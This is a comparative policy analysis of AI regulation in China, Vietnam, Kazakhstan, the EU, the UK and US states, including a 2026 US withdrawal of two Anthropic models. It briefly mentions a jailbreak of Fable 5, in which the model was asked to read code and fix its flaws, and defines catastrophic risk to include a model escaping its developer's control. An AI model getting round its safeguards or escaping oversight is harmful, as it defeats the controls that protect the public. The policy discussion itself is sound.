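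The law probably took a European form partly because the ministry had about three months to prepare it, and the EU text offered ready definitions, tiers and procedures. Officials drew on the EU and South Korea for safeguards and on Japan for ways to promote the industry, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

Trade may have mattered too. A Vietnamese company that sells AI in Europe has to meet EU rules anyway, so similar rules at home cost it less to follow. The law encourages agreements between countries to recognise each other's conformity assessments, which would be much easier if their procedures were similar. But a company that follows Vietnam's looser rule on credit scoring would still have to do more work before selling its tool in the EU.

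The evidence that the law attracts investors is mixed. The law promises a state AI fund, vouchers for computing power and the sandbox, but Lam Le reports that two industry groups representing large American technology companies were unhappy with it. One said the consultation was too rushed for serious feedback, and the other warned that companies might stay out of the market if they didn't get more time to prepare.

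Foreign governments also offered advice. Australia and Vietnam have a cooperation programme for 2023 to 2026 covering AI governance and human rights online, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Human-centred governance seen as key to AI development* (2025). It is unknown whether Australian advice changed any clause of the law.

Prestige is a plausible motive for both countries' laws, but it's hard to measure. Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) note in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that Kazakhstan was the first to adopt one in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. Attracting investment is also one of the Kazakh law's main stated objectives. There is much less evidence about Kazakhstan's motives than about Vietnam's.

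China had less need for a general law because the CAC already controlled public chatbots through its filing rules. Vietnam and Kazakhstan had no comparable system.

### Has anyone copied China's filing system?

Vietnam's notification procedure resembles Chinese filing mostly in its administrative steps. A company assesses its own system, sends documents to a ministry before launch, and gets a code for a public database.

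| | Vietnam's notification | China's model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of harm, or of misleading users | A generative AI service for the public |
| Testing | By the provider, or by an outside body for a few systems | By the company, then by provincial and central officials |
| Questions on political content | None known | Required |
| Power to stop a launch | None at notification, though officials can suspend a system later | Officials can withhold the filing number |

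Vietnam already had strict rules on speech when it passed its AI law. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the government impose penalties for a chatbot's political answers without testing the model first.

Kazakhstan's AI law is even further from the Chinese model because it requires no notification. The Gulf states have no known tests before launch. Russia's proposed state testing is closest to the Chinese model, but it is optional, and there is no clear sign that Russia took the idea from China.

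None of these five states has copied China's model filing system, though a country outside this group may have. The system would be hard to copy because it relies on a regulator with offices in every province and on domestic developers that can replace blocked foreign chatbots. Vietnamese start-ups often build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and would lose access to them if those companies refused to submit their models for political testing.

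China may soon have another way to promote its approach. On 6 November 2026, its legislature ratified the agreement on establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the vote but gives no details of the organisation's members or powers.

Ratification commits China to the agreement but does not oblige any other country to adopt Chinese rules. Members would have only the duties the agreement sets out. The organisation could not require Kazakhstan, for example, to test chatbots before launch unless the agreement allows it to make binding decisions.

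China could still spread parts of its system by softer means, such as training foreign officials, sharing test questions or promoting technical standards. Standards are probably China's most promising route, because a government could adopt a test like GB/T 45654-2025 and replace the political questions with its own. It would be clear evidence of copying if a member state required models to pass official tests of their answers before launch.

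## How registration and approval differ in democracies

Democracies also keep registers of algorithms, and some require the developers of very large models to report to a regulator. In most of these systems, a company can launch after filing, without waiting for approval. The American federal government is the main exception. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, ten days after President Trump signed an order that described government review of new models as voluntary.

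### China's register and the British one

Pi and colleagues compared China's filing system with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), under which public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They examined the two systems' official rules, explanatory notes and application templates on five points: aims, legal basis, scope, required information, and disclosure and updating. They also analysed the published entries. Their main finding is that China's system controls which private services may reach the public, while the UK's makes the government's own use of algorithms public.

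The UK launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and made it mandatory for central government departments and some other public bodies in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. Departments fill in the same template for every kind of tool, with a short overview and a longer section on how the tool works and its effects. They publish both parts online, where anyone can search them. There were fewer than ten records in 2022 and about eighty by 2025.

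Nobody outside the department checks these records, and a department that publishes nothing faces no penalty. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record for a tool that grades the risk of future domestic abuse. In the record, which lists 46 risk factors, the police promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the record, and outsiders learned from other sources that the project was on hold.

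The comparison is limited because the two registers cover different things. A British chatbot company has no duties under the ATRS, and a Chinese ministry that uses an algorithm internally doesn't have to file it with the CAC. The study therefore provides little evidence about how democracies regulate private developers. EU law and several American state laws are a closer match for Chinese model filing.

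### The EU's notification duty and its database

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't approve models before launch, but it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and the developer can challenge that order in the EU courts.

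The EU threshold is low enough to affect Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training run known by October 2026 used twice as much compute as the threshold.

A separate EU database will list high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must register themselves and each system before putting it on the market, and public bodies must register their use of such systems. Most entries will be public, but those on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only the authorities can read. Providers that fail to register face the same maximum fine.

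The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems. Pi and colleagues note that Europe has so far had no register of private companies' AI systems. The EU database would cover both private products, as the Chinese register does, and government use, as the British one does.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

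California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning those with more than US$500 million in revenue in the previous year.

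New York's law asks for the most paperwork. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) and National Law Review, the main duties are these:

- Large developers publish a safety framework on how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents.
- All frontier developers publish a report with each new or substantially changed model.
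- They report critical safety incidents to a new state office, DIGIT, within 72 hours, or to public safety authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- Every quarter, large developers send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.
- Large developers register by 1 January 2027 and renew their disclosure statement at least every two years.

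A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over US$1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The quarterly summaries cover developers' internal use of their models, which Chinese model filing does not cover.

Incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). But DIGIT will publish an annual summary of the reports it receives, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

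California requires similar frameworks and model reports, and protects whistleblowers. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as similar, but with added independent audits of safety compliance.

Fines reach US$1 million per violation in California. In New York they reach US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones. For developers with revenue just above the threshold, US$1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so publicity and lawsuits may worry them more than fines.

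None of the three laws requires a state office to approve a model before launch. Under a December 2025 presidential order, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though it had filed no lawsuits by March 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). A federal court could strike down the RAISE Act, but no Chinese court can strike down a CAC rule.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

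In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking skills. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government. The order states that nothing in its section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It left the definition of a covered model for later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline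 to take part.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

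The letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had a strong interest in playing down the problem, but the department had published nothing that outsiders could use to check the company's argument.

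The restrictions ended in stages:

- 26 June: the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its letter, which mentions "significant progress" in talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on future releases.
- 30 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, after Anthropic had added safeguards.
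- 1 July: Anthropic restored access, 19 days after the letter.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed this. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreign nationals everywhere. Anthropic has also arguably exported nothing, because a person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code.

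According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote access to software as outside its rules. A bill in Congress would extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks the power to regulate it now.

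The department could reply that access alone can let rivals copy a model's abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude ordinary finished software, even though people can reconstruct its source code with enough effort.

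Courts have had little chance to settle the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so challengers are mostly limited to arguing that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

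### A voluntary review that works somewhat like a licence

At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, Adam Conner argues that although no single event amounts to licensing, together they do, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know about the review framework, including which models it covers, who has access to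 it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner's description is mostly convincing, but the evidence has gaps. Fable 5 was already on the market, so the June letter was a recall rather than a refusal of permission to launch. OpenAI agreed to its delay, and no company is known to have tested what happens if it refuses. If a developer launched a covered model without review and faced no consequences, the case for calling this licensing would be much weaker.

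The arrangement also lacks the legal form of a licence. It has no published criteria and no formal refusal that could be appealed, and the order states that it gives nobody enforceable rights. This makes it quite similar to Chinese model filing, in which officials can keep a product waiting without ever rejecting it. Both lack the form of a licence for similar legal reasons. Chinese ministries can't create licences through departmental rules, and Just Security argues that American courts would quickly block a permit scheme without a basis in statute.

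The administration finished the framework by early August and has kept it secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither officials nor companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model. In June, officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

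Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that under older export controls, the government published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, and kept its assessment methods classified. The administration could do the same for AI.

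Federal policy has since added another set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Illinois will require audits by law, whereas the White House's statement mentions no penalty for missing the deadline.

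### The instruments side by side

The last column of the table includes orders to withdraw a model, because several of these authorities have no approval to refuse.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who is bound | State's own systems covered? | Can the authority block a launch? | What is published | Can a company go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: model filing | Generative AI for the public that meets the public-opinion test | Service providers | Only if they serve the public | Yes, by withholding the number | Basic details of successful filings | No clear route, since there is rarely a formal refusal |
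| UK: ATRS | A tool that affects or deals with the public | Central government and some other public bodies | Yes, and only those | No | Both parts of each record | There is no refusal to challenge |
| EU: large models | Over 10^25 FLOP | Model developers | If a public body offers such a model, except for defence and national security | Not at notification, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | A list of the models | Yes, in the EU courts |
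| EU: high-risk database | A listed high-risk use | Providers, and public bodies as users | Yes, with the same exception | Not at registration, but authorities can order a withdrawal | Most entries, but not policing, migration or borders | Yes, in national courts |
| California, New York and Illinois | A frontier model (over 10^26 operations in California and New York) | Developers | No | No | Safety frameworks and model reports | Yes, against fines |
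| US: federal review | NSA designation after classified tests | Developers that take part | No | Not formally | Nothing | No formal refusal, and no rights under the order |
| US: export-control letter | A decision by the Commerce Department | The company that receives it | No | Yes, through the licence requirement | Nothing required | Yes, on limited grounds |

### Differences of kind and differences of degree

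China differs in kind from the democracies because its officials test a model's answers on politics. Chinese developers have to meet pass marks for those answers, and no democratic instrument in the table sets any. The nearest American counterpart, a 2025 presidential order against "woke AI", covers only models that federal agencies buy, so developers that don't sell to the government can ignore it. A Chinese developer has to pass the political test before it can offer a model to the public.

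The British and EU registers also differ from China's because they make public bodies disclose their own systems. China's filing rules apply to a state body only when it offers a service to the public, as some hospitals do.

China, the EU and the United States can all stop a model, so the difference is more one of degree. China usually does so before launch, the EU can do so afterwards, and the United States has done so with two models that were already public. Testing also differs by degree. Developers do most of it everywhere, but Chinese officials repeat the tests for every model filing, while American officials test only the most capable models. China had 1,245 filed services by the end of October 2026, while the American state laws probably bind no more than a few dozen companies.

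Access to courts is harder to classify. An EU developer ordered to withdraw its model can challenge that formal decision before independent judges. A Chinese applicant usually has neither a formal decision to challenge nor independent judges to hear the case, which is a difference in kind. But an American developer in the federal review is closer to the Chinese position, because a request to delay a launch is not a decision it can easily challenge in court.

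### Secrecy in democracies

A reasonable objection is that democracies use the same methods when they think the stakes are high enough. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order supports this, since it came without warning or published reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). An American developer that delays a launch at officials' request is in much the same position as a Chinese company that officials tell not to buy Nvidia chips.

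The two cases differed in how other people could respond. Anthropic published its objections on the day it received the letter, and Bloomberg printed the letter itself on 16 June. Two days later, members of Congress questioned the action in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The customer sued within the week. In China, the CAC withheld its full decision against DiDi in 2022, and no court or legislature seems to have made it explain the decision.

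These outside checks exposed the order, but the evidence that lawsuits or congressional pressure sped up its withdrawal is weak. In his letter, Lutnick credited talks with Anthropic, and no court is known to have ruled before the controls ended. Officials may still have wanted to avoid a ruling. Many disputes in China also end in a private settlement between a company and the executive.

Freedom-of-information law has also had mixed results. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the secret framework, but that the pages revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the White House declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement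 with the group.

Congress could make the difference from China much clearer by passing a law. Conner wants one that lets the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute. Chinese scholars want similar protections for companies that file, but they have to persuade the authorities that run the system, while American critics can also try to elect a different Congress.

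## Whether categories built on democracies distort the comparison

Terms such as "independent regulator", "voluntary standard", "consultation" and "transparency register" come mostly from countries with independent courts, competing parties and a free press. China also has regulators, standards, comment periods and registers, but it lacks most of these conditions. If the terms carry hidden assumptions, using them to compare the two kinds of country could mislead even when every fact is correct.

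### The argument in four steps

1. A term such as "consultation" names a procedure, but people who use it also assume the institutions that make the procedure work, such as newspapers that report ignored objections.
2. Where those institutions are missing, the same procedure does something different.
3. Comparisons usually match countries by procedure.
4. They therefore treat unlike things as alike.

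| Term | What it assumes | The Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Laws or courts protect the regulator from political orders | The CAC, which is also a party office |
| Voluntary standard | A company can ignore it and stay in business | GB/T 45654-2025, which officials use to decide filings |
| Consultation | Critics whom officials ignore can publish, sue or vote | A comment period, plus private lobbying |
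| Transparency register | The public can use it to check on the bodies listed | A list of approved services with few details |

China's algorithm register is the best-documented example. Pi and colleagues note that most research treats algorithm registers mainly as tools for transparency. China's register does badly by that measure, but the measure doesn't account for the register's role in controlling market access.

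However, the same study also weakens the argument by citing critics who call many registers "transparency theater" because the entries are too general for anyone to challenge a decision. Even in a country with courts and a free press, a register can therefore fail to give people the information they need to contest decisions.

### Sartori on conceptual stretching

Political scientists ran into this problem when they began to compare the whole world instead of a few Western countries. Giovanni Sartori described it in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). A concept covers the things that have certain properties. Scholars can make it cover more countries by openly dropping some of those properties. If they leave the properties vague instead, they make the mistake Sartori calls conceptual stretching.

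Sartori arranges concepts on a "ladder of abstraction", from broad terms with few properties to narrow terms with many. "Staff" exists in almost any society, "administration" in fewer, and "civil service" only in modern states. A similar ladder for AI registers might look like this:

| Level | Concept | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| High | An official list of AI systems | The Chinese, British, EU and Vietnamese lists |
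| Middle | A list that some systems must join before launch | China's model filing, the EU's high-risk database, Vietnam's portal |
| Low | A list that officials can keep a model off because of its answers | China's model filing |

All three levels are legitimate, but it is a mistake to compare countries at the top level and then draw conclusions that hold only at the bottom level.

Sartori supports only part of the argument. He thought scholars had greatly exaggerated the idea that the same structure has different functions in different countries. His example is elections, which can help a despot look legitimate, though free elections can't easily do that. If voters have real alternatives, candidates can compete and nobody can falsify the count, elections let people choose and dismiss their rulers in any country. Scholars had described elections too loosely, so they mistook two structures,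 free and unfree elections, for one structure with two functions.

Describing the procedures more exactly also removes most of the distortion in comparisons of consultation. Researchers don't need separate vocabularies for democracies and autocracies, because the procedures differ in structure. In the United States, an agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. China also publishes drafts, but its courts can't strike down a rule on those grounds.

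However, closed governments publish less of the information needed for an exact description. For example, nobody outside the CAC knows the pass marks in its own tests.

### Bradford's three models

*Digital Empires* (2023), by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, contains probably the best-known scheme for comparing digital regulation. Bradford told Tech Policy Press that the United States has a market-driven model, China a state-driven one and the EU a rights-driven one, each with its own vision of a digital society.

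Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, disputes two of the three labels. It is hard to describe the American government as leaving things to the market. It has paid for much of Silicon Valley's research, and a 2022 law provided about US$39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing. In 2021 the Commerce Department pressured the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC into handing over information about its customers. Europe's older liability shields for online platforms largely resemble the American ones, and Bradford acknowledges in her book that Greece, Hungary and Spain have used spyware against political opponents.

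Huq accepts the state-driven label for China. The labels for the democracies fit less well, apparently because they rely too much on how those governments describe themselves. This counts against the claim that democratic categories mainly distort the picture of autocracies.

The scheme works less well outside the three powers. Huq criticises Bradford's book, and much of the other literature, for ignoring Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. Vietnam could count as rights-driven because it has European risk tiers, or as state-driven because its ruling party controls the courts. The UAE is more literally state-driven than China, since the UAE's government owns its main AI company, while private companies have made most of China's filings.

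Bradford claims to describe only the central tendency of each model. That is a sensible precaution, but Huq points out that it makes the scheme hard to test, because any counterexample can count as an exception.

Bradford's forecast is easier to check. She expects digital democracies, including the United States, to align with the European model and face a Chinese-led group of autocracies. A review, *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires*, calls this forecast reassuring but possibly wishful thinking, and raises the question of what would happen if Donald Trump became president again. So far the doubt looks justified. The US government reviews new models in secret and without a statutory basis, and the EU has moved to postpone many of its rules.

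### Hard or soft law, one law or many

Two other common schemes are purely legal. One separates binding rules (hard law) from advisory ones (soft law). The other separates countries with one general AI law from those with many specific rules.

The distinction between hard and soft law is often misleading about which rules a company can ignore. China's safety standard is soft law, but a company that ignores it will struggle to get a filing number. Kazakhstan's AI law is hard law but sets no fines of its own. America's review of frontier models is formally voluntary, but the government had an obvious way to pressure developers after it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

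The American example shows that the scheme fails in a democracy too. It fails because "hard" and "soft" describe a document's legal status, while companies care about what happens if they don't comply.

Whether a country has a general AI law is also a poor guide to how strict it is. China tests every public chatbot that needs a model filing, although it has no general AI law. Kazakhstan has one but requires no notification. A general law usually makes rules harder to change, because a ministry can't rewrite a statute alone. This protection is weaker where the legislature rarely opposes the government. Vietnam's National Assembly, for example, passed the country's AI law almost unanimously.

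### Six countries sorted by form and by function

The table sorts six countries by the form of their AI rules. The regime labels come from Nord and colleagues and are for 2025, the latest year available.

| Country | V-Dem label | Form of the AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | Many specific rules, no general law |
| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Many specific rules, no general law |
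| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | General law with risk tiers |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | General law with risk tiers (the EU AI Act) |
| UAE | Closed autocracy | Little AI-specific law |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Mostly voluntary guidance |

This gives three pairs, and the two members of each pair have different regime labels. Legal form is therefore a poor guide to regime type, at least among these six.

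The next table asks what the rules and institutions do.

| Country | Who can block a model? | Who can contest the decision? | Do the rules bind the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The CAC, before launch | Hardly anyone, since there is rarely a formal refusal | Only when it serves the public |
| United States | The Commerce Department, through export licences | Companies and customers, on limited grounds | Not the frontier-model rules, though courts can enforce the Constitution |
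| Vietnam | The science ministry, after launch | Companies, but only in party-led courts | Partly, with exemptions for defence and security |
| Hungary | The European Commission or national authorities, after launch | Companies, in EU and national courts | Yes, except for defence and national security |
| UAE | The state as owner, for companies it controls | Outsiders have no clear route | Its data protection law exempts government bodies |
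| Singapore | Ministers, indirectly and after launch | Those affected, in the High Court | Its data protection law exempts public agencies |

Vietnam and Hungary look similar in form but differ sharply in who can contest a decision. A company in Hungary can go to judges whom its government does not appoint or control. China and the United States can both stop a model without publishing reasons, but a customer sued within days only in the United States. The UAE and Singapore both exempt the state from data protection law but differ on access to courts.

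In this group, regime type is related to the ability to contest a decision, but not to the power to block a model. The three closed autocracies are also the only three countries without independent courts to hear a challenge.

That second result is weaker than it looks because V-Dem counts constraints from courts as part of liberal democracy, so some link between its labels and access to courts exists almost by definition. Six countries chosen as illustrations also can't establish a general pattern. The functional table requires more judgment than the legal one, so another researcher might fill in several cells differently.

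### Singapore and Hungary as hard cases

Singapore has elections that look competitive, a respected commercial judiciary and a party that has governed since 1959. Its AI governance framework is voluntary for companies and, as Huq notes, was released in January 2019, two years before the EU proposed its AI Act.

Singapore's government has firmer powers under a 2019 law on online falsehoods. A minister can order someone to correct or remove a false statement of fact, and can have access to a website blocked if the site ignores certain orders. A chatbot's answers could plausibly fall under this law. People can appeal to the High Court, and in 2021 the country's highest court partly upheld an appeal by an opposition party. So Singapore, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy, has the courts that people seem to assume when they use the word "voluntary".

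Voluntary guidance may mean more in Singapore because the ruling party has always had the votes to make it compulsory. But a British government with a large majority could do the same, so the relevant difference would be the size of a government's majority rather than the type of regime.

Hungary is hard to classify for a different reason. The EU AI Act applies there as it does in Sweden. But in March 2025, parliament took one week to pass a law that lets police use facial recognition to identify demonstrators, according to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026). The underlying system dates from 2016, when Hungary allowed its use against terrorists and international criminals. It draws on photos from identity cards, passports and driving licences, so it covers most Hungarians.

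Police opened no cases against people who took part in that year's Pride march. Máté Szabó of the civil liberties group TASZ told an audience that the cameras had still served as a warning that anyone who took part could be identified later.

The AI Act bans most police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, but it classifies identification from recorded footage as high-risk and allows it if the police meet certain duties. A demonstrator in Hungary would learn very little about the risk of being identified from a table that lists the country's rules as "EU AI Act".

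V-Dem's label predates the election of April 2026, which Viktor Orbán's government lost. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) urged the new government to end rule by decree, used under successive states of emergency since 2020. By July the European Commission saw progress but wanted further court reform, stricter anti-corruption rules and more transparency, according to Pester Lloyd's *EU fordert weitere Rechtsstaatsreformen in Ungarn* (2026).

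Hungary's new government has treated the 2025 Pride ban and the facial recognition law differently. In April 2026 the EU's highest court ruled against Hungary's restrictions on showing LGBTQ content to minors, which the Orbán government had used to justify banning Pride. Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law after EU court ruling* (2026) reported in September that an amendment was under way, and News.at's *Umstrittenes "Kinderschutzgesetz" in Ungarn reformiert* reported that parliament removed the bans. The facial recognition law was still in force in early September.

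An outside court can therefore bind the Hungarian state, which nobody can do to the Chinese state. But whether Hungary complies also depends on who governs it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, because the Orbán government had not obeyed an earlier ruling on asylum.

### The opposite mistake: one type called "authoritarian"

A researcher who avoids categories built on democracies can easily end up putting all non-democracies in a single category. V-Dem's 92 autocracies (35 closed and 57 electoral) include China, Singapore and Haiti, which have very little in common as regulators of technology.

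Research on China has contradicted this simplification for decades. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy policy, described ministries and provinces that had to bargain because none could force a decision on the others. Scholars call this fragmented authoritarianism. Andrew Mertha updated the idea in 2009 by examining disputes over dams, in which journalists, activists and lower-level officials also influenced the outcome.

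The bargaining over China's 2023 generative AI measures fits this account well. Abu Dhabi appears to have much less such bargaining, at least in public. The chairman of G42 also chairs the council that directs AI policy, so a company there has fewer rival agencies to appeal to.

Consultation in China also serves a purpose. Baogang He and Mark Warren's *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011) argues that rulers can invite discussion to gain information and legitimacy without giving up power. Sartori thought that citizens in any country could pass information to their rulers, but that only competing parties could keep pressing a demand until it became policy. A Chinese comment period lets officials learn that a clause is unworkable, but it gives people who want less political filtering no way to press for it.

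Officials who want a strong industry have reason to listen to companies even when those companies can't threaten them, but they have far less reason to listen to ordinary users.

### What "AI-tocracy" found

Another common assumption is that autocracies must hold back innovation, because entrepreneurs fear expropriation and rulers fear change. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this on facial recognition in China. They combined data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news from 2014 to 2020, nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

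The study has two halves. The first asks whether the technology helps the government keep control:

- Unrest led to purchases. When a prefecture (the level below a province) had one standard deviation more unrest, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. That is very roughly 0.7 extra contracts for 18 extra events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter.
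- The link seems to be causal. Some other factor might have raised both unrest and purchases, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that local weather helped to predict. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, but is unlikely to make police buy software for other reasons. The estimated effect was larger this way, at 0.35 to 0.38.
- The purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more police AI. Similar purchases by agencies outside public security made no such difference.

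The second half covers what happened to the companies. Two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. It had also produced more software for commercial customers. These companies became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

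This is strong evidence against the claim that autocracy must hold back innovation, but weaker evidence about how much innovation China gained. The researchers counted registered products, which are mostly small advances, and their software sorted products by type of customer with a median accuracy of only 72%. The tripling in exports starts from a low base, since they identified just 176 export deals in total. News reports may also miss some unrest, although the unrest counts closely matched those from another source. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation, or that AI is the main source of its stability.

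The findings may not apply to chatbots. Police contracts gave companies money and access to government data, both of which also help to train facial recognition for shops. A chatbot developer gets no comparable data from a rule about which political questions its model must refuse. The study period also ended before model filing existed, so the results don't show whether filing helps or harms companies.

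The study does expose a gap in comparisons of AI rules. The main mechanism it describes is government procurement, which neither the hard–soft scheme nor the general–specific one includes. Democracies use procurement too. Beraja and colleagues give the example of DARPA, the American military research agency, whose funding helped create the internet.

### What policy databases count

A dataset that covers many countries and records both regime type and what AI rules do in practice would best settle these questions, but none seems to exist. Stanford's AI Index counts laws that mention AI, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a database of national AI policies. Both help track published texts but are poor measures of control in practice.

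A database of official documents would leave out some of the ways governments control AI. It would record only one step in China's restrictions on Nvidia chips, the summons of July 2025, because China published no text for the later steps. It would also omit the American government's secret framework for reviewing models and what the UAE's rulers tell G42's managers. But it would count Kazakhstan's general AI law in full.

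The bias probably makes closed autocracies look less active than they are, since they can more easily govern through private instructions. A researcher using such counts might conclude that democracies regulate AI more, even if they only publish more of their rules.

Regime labels add uncertainty to the comparison. Nord and colleagues list 13 democracies that might be autocracies and 8 autocracies that might be democracies, together 21 of 179 countries, or about 12%. Labels also lag behind events, as in Hungary.

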